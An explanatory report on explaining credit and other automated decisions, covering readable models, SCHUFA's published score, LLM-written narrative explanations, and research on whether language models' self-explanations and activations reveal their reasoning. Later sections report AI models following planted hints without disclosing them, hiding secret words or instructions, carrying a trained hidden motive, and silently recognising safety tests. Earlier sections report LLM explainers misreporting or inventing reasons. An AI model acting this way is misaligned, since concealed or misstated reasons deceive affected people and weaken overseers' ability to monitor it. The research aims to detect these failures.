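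The exact rule for the applicant's region (D at least as high as both I and Y) is never wrong about the people it covers, but it covers only 385 of the 643 refusals. It seems the better choice for a letter to one person. An auditor who wants to know how the lender treats everyone would learn more from the rule that is right 92% of the time, as long as the lender also disclosed the error rate.

These figures depend on the invented population. If most real applicants had little debt, the rules would rank differently, so a lender should test its explanations on its own applicants.

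### Using a model that people can read

The lender could also use the 923-match rule as its model. The rule would then correctly explain every decision, but the 77 people it treats differently would lose their loans. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether they would have repaid, which the lender can learn only from data on past loans.

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper made the best-known case for using readable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because it would then be the same model and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

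Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful columns in a table, she finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on properly prepared data. Many models can usually fit the same data almost equally well, and she thinks at least one of them is probably readable. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. Errors are also easier to find in a readable model, and she describes cases in which typing mistakes in COMPAS's many inputs may have affected people's freedom.

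Cynthia Rudin argues that a good readable model probably exists, but she does not prove it, and finding one can take more skill and computing than training a network. Companies that sell secret formulas have little reason to look for one. She therefore suggests that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well, which would make the lender responsible for searching.

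Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept this only in part, because they expect performance to conflict with readability only under particular conditions. A more complex model is more accurate when the true relationship is complicated, the data cover a wide range of values for each variable, and there are enough data to train it. It need not be more accurate when the data are well structured and the inputs are already informative. They also point out that people who understand a model can correct its faults, so readability sometimes improves performance.

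Credit data often look like the second kind. In a 2018 competition run by the American credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team built a readable model for home-equity loans that was about as accurate as the best opaque models they could train. For tables in general, the evidence has shifted more than once. In 2022 Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found that large collections of decision trees still beat deep networks on medium-sized tables, though collections of hundreds of trees aren't readable either. In 2025 the developers of TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, reported clearly better results than tree collections on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A lender that chooses a readable model may therefore be giving up more accuracy than it would have a few years earlier, but an average across many tables can't show whether that is true for the lender's own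 data.

For images, the fairest comparison is between a concept bottleneck and an ordinary network. The modern concept bottleneck, introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, did as well as a standard network at grading arthritis in knee X-rays, but was two or three percentage points less accurate at identifying bird species. For text, Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models with a concept bottleneck could compete with ordinary ones at sorting documents into categories. However, only the final step of these models is readable, because the network that detects the concepts is as opaque as any other.

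### SCHUFA's published points

Germany's largest credit agency, SCHUFA, has tried something close to what Rudin recommends. It holds data on about 68 million people, and on 17 March 2026 it introduced a score that consumers can calculate themselves. Like the old scores, the new one uses logistic regression rather than a deep network, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, a report on SCHUFA's plans before the launch. People still couldn't follow the old scores, because there were more than 50 versions and the factors interacted. Applying for a credit card at a new bank could affect six factors at once. When consumers asked how a new contract would affect their rating, SCHUFA could only answer that it depended on the individual case.

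A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes the reform as a cut from about 250 data attributes to 12 criteria. According to a newspaper report republished by BIIA, a trade association, SCHUFA chose the 12 from 250 possible criteria. If that is right, each old score may have used fewer than 250, and the simplification was smaller than it sounds. People can still make mistakes about a published formula. The law firm lists the consumer's age among the 12 criteria, but SCHUFA awards no points for it.

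The total is the sum of the points for each criterion. The maximum for each comes from Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*, and the right-hand column shows an invented consumer. She has paid all her bills, has lived at her address for ten years, and has had her credit card and bank account for more than 20 years. She has no mortgage, but two years ago she took out a loan that will run for another seven years.

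| Criterion | Maximum points | Invented consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | 264 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | 99 |
| Time at current address | 94 | 63 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 81 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 69 |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 66 | 66 |
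| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | 0 |
| Mortgage | 55 | 0 |
| Verified identity | 38 | 38 |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | 36 |
| Status of instalment loans | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 999 | 833 |

The top class, "excellent", starts at 776 points and the next, "good", at 709, according to mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. Our consumer is considering moving house. SCHUFA gives no points for the first seven months at an address, so she would lose 63 points and drop to 770, which is in the "good" class. After seven months she would get six points and be "excellent" again, with exactly 776. If she needs another loan, she can apply before she moves or wait until seven months afterwards.

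None of this required an explanation method. The criteria don't interact, so losing ten years at an address lowers anyone's score by 63 points, whatever else is on their record. Single replacements and Shapley values would also match if both used the same reference case.

Not all of the arithmetic leads to useful advice. A consumer whose identity SCHUFA hasn't verified can quite easily gain 38 points by having it verified. A mortgage adds 55 points, but improving a credit score isn't a good reason to buy a house. Someone who has settled a payment default gets 100 points instead of 264 and can only wait for this to rise to 135 after one year and 152 after two. While a default remains unpaid, SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score.

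People may also need the points themselves explained. The consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) examined complaints that German advice centres received between March and May. One man with more than 300,000 euros in accessible savings and no debts had scored 695, two classes below "excellent". Another person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. SCHUFA answers that, statistically, people who have recently moved run into payment difficulties more often. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why this person's own move makes them a worse risk. Others reported that SCHUFA had answered specific questions with general information, and some felt pressure to avoid switching banks or phone providers. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

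### What the simpler score cost

According to heise online, Andre Muhle, SCHUFA's head of decision strategies, said before the launch that newer data on how people shop and borrow would by themselves have made the score considerably better at separating people who default from people who don't. But SCHUFA lost this gain in accuracy by removing factors that it found hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards. Muhle expected the new score to perform about as well as the old one.

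The readable score, then, was as accurate as the old ones, but SCHUFA gave up the entire improvement it could have made by building the best score from the same data. Muhle gave no figures in that report, the model wasn't final when he spoke, and SCHUFA has an obvious interest in the result. The company also ruled out complex AI models because they would be harder to explain, so we can't tell from the reform how much more accurate a deep network would have been.

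Some of the simplification may have improved the score. SCHUFA now counts several credit enquiries within 28 days as one, because people who use comparison websites can trigger many enquiries without being in financial trouble. SCHUFA says that this and other changes cut the weight of enquiries from 40% in its previous score for banks to about 20%. This is consistent with the published scoring, in which the two enquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999 points, or just under 22%.

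In SCHUFA's one other published comparison, which used the same stored data for both scores, about 8% of people fell into a lower class under the new score, 9% rose and 83% stayed where they were, according to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score stuft viele Verbraucher deutlich schlechter ein*, an article on a German welfare-advice site. These figures show how often the two scores disagree, but to show which is right, SCHUFA would have to publish how many people in each class of each system later defaulted.

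The score that consumers can calculate may not be the one used to decide their application. *Neuer Schufa Score* reports that in spring 2026 only about a quarter of the companies that had used the old industry scores had switched to the new one, and that the rest have until the end of 2028. Lenders also consider information outside the twelve criteria, such as income. In September, Hampel and Heck's *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt* disputed the impression that consumers now had a single transparent score. SCHUFA had been offering banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025 without showing it to consumers. *Bericht*, a news summary of the investigation, adds that SCHUFA sends out about 300 mortgage scores a week, compared with about 300,000 of the new scores. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised only one score, and that it would publish the mortgage score's criteria once that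 score became relevant to consumers.

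## Having a language model write the explanation

A lender has to turn a list of attributions into sentences before putting it in a letter. It can write a fixed template, or it can give the numbers to a language model and ask for a paragraph, which researchers call a narrative explanation. The language model only puts the attributions, or sometimes a counterfactual, into prose, and had no part in the decision.

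Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) presented an early system of this kind, XAIstories, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. It gave GPT-4 either SHAP values or a counterfactual and asked for a story. For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4 the decision without an explanation, so it had to guess at the reasons. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) split the work between a narrator, which writes the text, and a grader, which scores it. Both systems were meant to help people who can't read a SHAP chart, such as the business team whose charts an interviewee had to sort by hand.

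### What goes into the prompt

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, use a prompt with five parts. For the refused loan (I = 3, D = 4, Y = 3), it would contain:

- what the lender's data describe and what the network predicts
- what a Shapley value means
- the applicant's figures, the averages among accepted applicants, the score of 0 and the threshold of 30
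- the three most important factors, with their Shapley values: debt −37.5, time in the job −7.5 and income −5
- instructions on content, style and length

The language model can compare the applicant with the averages, but these may differ from the reference case used to calculate the Shapley values. The invented lender compared the applicant with one person who owed 10,000 euros. If accepted applicants owe 15,000 euros on average, the letter might mention that figure even though the calculation didn't use it.

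Some researchers also instruct the language model to include more than the attributions contain. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) tells it to write a continuous story with varied vocabulary and to identify the causes and effects behind the prediction. A Shapley value of −5 for income doesn't explain why income should matter, so the language model has to supply a reason from its general knowledge, and that reason may have nothing to do with the network.

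Medical systems may add more context. NEURON, which Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) built to explain predicted deaths from acute heart failure, combines SHAP values with the patient's clinical notes and a store of medical knowledge. Its explanations scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, against 0.558 for the SHAP output alone. A doctor may well prefer the fuller account, but the predictive model never received the notes, so an explanation can mention something true and medically important that had no effect on the prediction.

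### Two letters and a checker

Here is a faithful letter for the refused loan:

> We refused your application because it scored 0 points and we require 30. We compared it with an approved application that scored 50. Your debt of 40,000 euros accounts for 37.5 points of the 50-point difference, your three years in your current job for 7.5, and your income of 30,000 euros for 5.

A language model could also produce this one, because lenders usually care about income and the texts it learned from reflect that:

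> We refused your application mainly because your income of 30,000 euros is too low for this loan. Lenders need to know that borrowers can keep up their payments. Your debt of 40,000 euros also counted against you, and your three years in your current job lowered your score slightly.

Most borrowers would probably find the second letter more natural. To catch its error, a lender can use a method from *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024). Another language model reads the letter without seeing the attributions. For each factor, it extracts the rank, the sign (whether the factor helped or hurt) and the value (the applicant's figure). An ordinary program then compares these with the source. For the second letter, the comparison looks like this:

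| Factor | Rank by Shapley value | Rank in the letter | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 2 | Correct | Correct |
| Time in the job | 2 | 3 | Correct | Correct |
| Income | 3 | 1 | Correct | Correct |

Sign accuracy and value accuracy are both 100%, but rank accuracy is 0%, because moving income from third place to first also moves the other two factors down.

The checker ignores everything else in the letter, including the sentence about what lenders need to know. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to assess such additions by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) later repeated the attempt, without useful results. Even if perplexity had worked, it would have measured plausibility, and the second letter is already plausible.

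The check can also miss false claims about the network, because it compares the letter only with the attributions. Suppose the faithful letter ended, "With an income of 40,000 euros, you would have scored 5 points." The factor, rank, sign and value would all still match the source, but the sentence would be false because the score would stay at 0.

### How often the paragraphs are wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured these errors in November 2026. They used data on German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary-school pupils and American law-school applicants. For each dataset they trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and chose 100 people who had received an unfavourable decision. Most of the decisions were hypothetical, such as refusing a promotion to an employee who was likely to leave. Five language models then explained each decision using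 its top three factors.

| Language model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The researchers checked 100 of the checker's extractions against the texts by hand and found 94 entirely correct, so the checker's mistakes are too rare to explain the large differences between models. Better models than these five were available by the time the study appeared, and a lender willing to pay for a newer one could probably get better results.

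In about 82% of the ranking errors, the top three factors were correct but in the wrong order, as in the second loan letter. This may matter little if a letter lists all three reasons without ranking them, but it matters more if the letter begins with "mainly because", since borrowers are likely to work first on the factor that follows.

Sign errors are more serious. In 86% of them, the language model presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. A borrower could then try to change the thing that was helping. The two small models misreported more than half of the favourable factors in this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misreported 3%.

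### Expectations and invented reasons

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the paragraphs behind the differences they found between social groups and identified two causes. The first is that a language model's prior expectations override the data. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against them, because longer experience goes with stability and commitment. In the German data, having no current account sounds like a bad sign but improved an applicant's chances, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly.

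The other cause is that the language model makes up a reason to fit the outcome. For a third of the pupils, all three top factors pointed towards passing, yet the decision was to send them to remedial classes. Two of the language models presented good points as risks, and wrote that pupils who had never failed a class had records showing past difficulties. In the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini wrote that employees who had received outside job offers had received few, and suggested that this might reflect a lack of confidence in their current role.

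The pupils' paragraphs were hard to write because the prompt contained no real reason for the decision. The researchers had set the cut-off at a 10% risk of failing, so a pupil could have a lower risk than most and still exceed it. The same can happen with the loan. Suppose the lender's reference case is the applicant who scored 20 (I = 3, D = 2, Y = 4), and the lender refuses someone with the same income and debt but five years in the job, who scores 25. Time in the job has a Shapley value of +5 and the other two factors have 0, so no factor counts against this person. A truthful letter would have to explain that 25 is below the cut-off of 30. A language model instructed to explain the refusal using the top factors may instead present five years in the job as a weakness. The lender could prevent this by choosing a reference case that qualified for the loan.

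These errors can disadvantage one group even when the language model ignores group membership. More women than men in the Saudi data had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Removing sex and age from the prompt didn't solve this, because it still included work experience.

When the prompt included race, 38% of the paragraphs Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for non-white law-school applicants, but only 12% of those for white applicants, stated that race and gender had played no part in the decision. These assurances used up part of the 250-word limit, and the paragraphs for non-white applicants mentioned about 15% of the factors outside the top three, compared with 28% when the prompt left race out. Only the two most expensive models produced no significant differences between groups, and only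 when they were given no information about protected characteristics. A lender that runs a small model on its own computers to keep applicants' data private may therefore have to accept less faithful letters.

### Checking and rewriting

A lender can send a faulty paragraph back for correction. In March 2026, He and Martens tested a loop in which a language model writes the text, a checker lists the errors and the model tries again. They used 100 paragraphs about five datasets, including German credit and the risk of stroke, and each paragraph covered four factors. To leave room for improvement, they started with the worst of four batches from an older DeepSeek model, in which 31 paragraphs contained errors.

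The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the simplest design, in which the checker reported only which factor was wrong and whether the error was in its rank, sign or value. By the checker's count, the number of unfaithful paragraphs fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 14 unfaithful paragraphs with the same brief feedback and 5 with exact instructions on what to change. For most models, further rounds added little.

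Adding another language model to edit the text for flow mostly undid the gains. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 28 of the 100 paragraphs were still unfaithful after two rewrites. The editor sometimes suggested grouping similar factors, which changed their order, or reversing a factor's effect to match common sense. This is a reason to be cautious with prompts that ask for a good story. A lender that uses an editor should run the factual check last.

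The checker itself made some of the remaining errors. If a paragraph describes one factor as "slightly" important and another as "minor", it is hard to tell which ranks higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes avoided this problem by writing "the second most impactful factor", which would help a borrower as well as the checker. He and Martens also had five language models extract the facts and vote on the result, which reduced the best design's errors from 3 to 1. Voting increased the errors for some designs that used DeepSeek-V3.2, because that model was better at extracting the facts than most of the other voters.

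The final counts may overstate how well the method works, because the loop rewrites each paragraph until it passes the checker, and the same checker then measures the result. He and Martens assumed that the checker rarely passes a faulty paragraph, since the 2024 study had found no such cases. Their scoring also treats a missing figure as correct, so a letter that mentioned "high debt" without an amount would lose no points. Van den Bulck and colleagues leave missing figures out of the calculation. A lender that wants letters to include figures would need to check for them separately.

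For a decision with three inputs, a template would be cheaper and safer than any of these loops. A program could fill in everything in the faithful loan letter. A language model is more useful when there are hundreds of possible factors, or when a borrower wants to ask follow-up questions, which Zytek and colleagues saw as the next step.

### Whether the text helps readers

People generally like the added text. In a small preliminary test in *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025), laypeople's average clarity rating rose from 1.55 with a SHAP chart alone to 3.28 with text suited to the case. Doctors already found the chart clear and preferred short explanations.

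Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, ran a larger experiment and published their plan before analysing the results. They showed 128 people seven explanations, including SHAP charts and a heat map, both with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. After each one, participants rated on five-point scales whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction. The text raised ratings of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and ratings of trust by 0.26 points. Ratings rose most among people who rarely used explanation tools. An earlier run with 63 people and GPT-4o had produced similar increases.

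The experiment measured only what people thought they understood. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that fluent text may create an illusion of understanding, and leave tests of comprehension, error detection and reliance to future work. The rise in trust is especially hard to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to describe how the explanation helps users and to include any accuracy gains. In one text, participants read that heat maps had raised the detection of faulty circuit boards from 82% to 93%. Reading that could increase a person's trust even if they had learned nothing about how the model reached its prediction. The participants also weren't typical borrowers, since 59% said they used explanation tools at least once a week.

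Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, did measure performance, but their readers were language models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of a model's weekly forecasts of a household's electricity use, and then acted as readers. They made 2,730 judgments on five tasks:

| Task | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
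| The same, with a control text about another week | 45.0% | 47.9% (control text: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would change with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new forecast after seeing five examples, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the small gains was statistically significant, although the experiment was too small to rule out modest benefits. Lukassen and colleagues also argue that text raises confidence whatever it is about. In the second task, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with text about another week. This evidence is only suggestive, because the increase with the unrelated text narrowly missed statistical significance.

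The last result is the most worrying. The researchers had altered the household's past consumption data so that winter weeks looked low and summer weeks high, which made the forecasts unreliable. The explanations described the attributions as if they were sensible, and readers detected the unreliable forecasts half as often. With unaltered data, the text slightly increased the share of forecasts that readers correctly accepted, from 95% to 98%. The text seems to have made readers more willing to accept any forecast. Checking it against the attributions wouldn't have prevented this, because the attributions came from false data.

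We can't assume that people would react the same way. Language models can read a table of SHAP values directly, so a paragraph that repeats the table may add little for them but help a borrower a lot. People may also be more easily reassured by fluent prose, as Lukassen and colleagues suspect, but their experiment doesn't test that.

The closest evidence from studies with people is mixed. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people predictions by GPT-4o, most of them with GPT-4o's explanations of its own answers. The explanations didn't make people's decisions more accurate. People followed the predictions more often when the text was neutral, but much of the increase seemed to come from following wrong predictions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), by contrast, written explanations of AI advice raised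 the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, though the margin of error extended down to almost no effect.

Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing readers a separate warning before the explanation when a case is unlike the training data. A loan officer would then learn that an applicant's figures were unusual before reading a fluent account of how they led to the score.

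## Explaining a language model's own answers

So far, a language model has only put another model's numbers into words. Suppose the lender lets a language model make the decision instead. The lender gives it the refused application (an income of 30,000 euros, a debt of 40,000 and three years in the job) and a letter from the applicant, and the model answers "refuse".

The lender can now ask the model that made a decision to explain it, and will get a fluent answer within seconds. But that answer is another output of the same model, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached the decision.

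Attributions are less helpful than before because the inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the letter includes the sentence "I have never missed a payment". Deleting "never" turns it into an admission, so that word will probably get a large number. Deleting "missed" leaves nonsense. No single word's number represents the applicant's good record, which the sentence conveys as a whole. Scoring whole sentences would help, but the effect of each sentence also depends on the others, and a long file contains hundreds of sentences.

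Researchers have therefore looked for explanations in what the model writes about itself, and in its internal activity.

### Planted hints

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and all of them can justify an answer afterwards. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers often tested these explanations by adding a hint to the prompt. The lender could submit the same application twice, the second time with a note that a senior colleague expects a refusal. If the answer changes from "approve" to "refuse", the note caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention the note.

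Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, and Chen and colleagues ran similar ones in 2025 on newer models that reason at length. In both studies, models often followed the hint but didn't mention it in their reasons. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues instead cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The models often gave the same answer anyway, which suggests that the answer hadn't depended on those steps.

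Planting a hint lets researchers know one fact about the decision for certain, but an explanation could mention the hint and still be wrong about everything else. The test also needs models that are influenced by hints, and newer models are influenced less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admits that it had no viable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

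Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, as a faithful explanation should. For example, a loan officer who reads that the model rejected an application because of the applicant's debt should be better able to predict its decision on a similar application with less debt. This test doesn't require the model to make a mistake.

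The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and explained its answers. The researchers paired the case in each question with another real case that differed in no more than two features, for a total of 7,000 pairs. Five language models then guessed the tested model's answer to the second case, once without its explanation of the first answer and once with it.

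If A₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, if correct guesses rise from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or 33%, because the explanation has removed a third of the errors. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the guesses worse.

Explanations from all 18 models helped. The scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%, which corresponds to between 3.8 and 10.8 more correct guesses per hundred. The average was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas.

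Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle can't have decided both cases.

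On the income dataset, observers were more likely to make mistakes when the second case differed in education or occupation than when it differed in sex, race or age. This suggests that the mistakes didn't come mainly from models hiding their biases. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting complicated criteria into words. They add that the tasks gave the models no obvious incentive to conceal their reasons, so the results may not carry over to settings where such an incentive exists.

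A larger objection is that any sensible explanation might help an observer, regardless of its source. The researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family (three strongest models) | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
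| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanation was better in every family, and take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The table also shows that explanations by other models, which had no such knowledge, gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Capable models probably judge these cases in similar ways, so a generic reason for the answer is usually a decent guide. The evidence for privileged knowledge is therefore a difference of about two to four percentage points.

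The observers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would learn. The tested models also don't always give the same answer to the same question, which limits how well anyone can predict them. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%. Its explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

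### Questions about an internal state

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In one small open model, each activation contains 3,584 numbers. Later layers use these numbers, so activations can contain information that never appears in the model's answer.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a question with a placeholder in it, such as "? Is this a positive review?", and insert the activation at the placeholder while the copy reads the question:

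h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the activation under study, h is the copy's activation at the placeholder, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow in space. The formula rescales v to the length of h so that neither outweighs the other.

The team trained its oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the studied model was following an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle had to describe the model's behaviour. In others, the oracle had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or reproduce up to 20 tokens from just before or after the point where the activation came from. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion parameters took 10 hours on one high-end chip.

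The oracles were tested on harder tasks than those they were trained on. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for looking inside a model. In another test, models followed a coded instruction and kept it secret, and the oracle uncovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of the four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that only question the model.

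Still, an oracle that finds the secret word in 21% of attempts is wrong most of the time. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they report that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

An auditor could ask an oracle whether the lender's model has inferred an applicant's sex from the letter, since one of the four tasks was to uncover a model's assumption about its user's gender. A "yes" would be a useful lead, but a model can represent an applicant's sex without using it in the decision. The auditor would still need to change the details that suggest the applicant's sex and see whether the decision changes.

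### Turning a state into text and back

An oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, and the wording of a question can influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up a story about memorable brand names.

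Their main proposal, which Anthropic published in May 2026, needs no questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version, R(z):

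L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report a score that compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

Score = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), the reconstructor returned (0.8, 0.6), and the average was (0.8, 0.2). The squared error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Guessing the average instead would give 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. If this case were typical, the score would be 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8.

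The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but gradients can't pass through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes many descriptions and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to good reconstructions.

This objective does not require readable English. In some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising, because one copy could still decode the other's gibberish. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting from ordinary language. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after this preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. To check the descriptions for a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their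 parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The most convincing result came from a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer.

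The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by editing a description of its activation. When the model was halfway through a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

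Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model has recognised a safety test but not mentioned it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports such signs 16% of the time in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They appeared less than 1% of the time in real conversations. In another exercise, an AI investigator had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3% with other tools.

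### False statements

The descriptions also contain made-up details. One for the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Most made-up details fit the theme of the text. For example, when describing a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and that statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

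Readers can look at the text to check a claim about it, but a claim about how the model used the text is much harder to check.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false statements with a short final stage of training, in which another language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Longer training of this kind made the descriptions vague. They also found that a better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more useful description. NLAs at first got better at naming the technique behind a maths answer and at revealing the period of a piece of prose, then got worse while the reconstructions continued to improve. Training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, so the descriptions may leave out what an investigator wants to know.

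In one of their tests, they again used a planted hint. They showed a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed. A second language model then judged from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. Performance didn't improve after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, and cite another 2026 study in which NLAs and similar tools were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting the effects of editing a prompt.

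For a refused borrower this is a serious limitation, since "what would have changed the decision?" is a question about other circumstances.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs text that identifies it, so a description can score well and still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.

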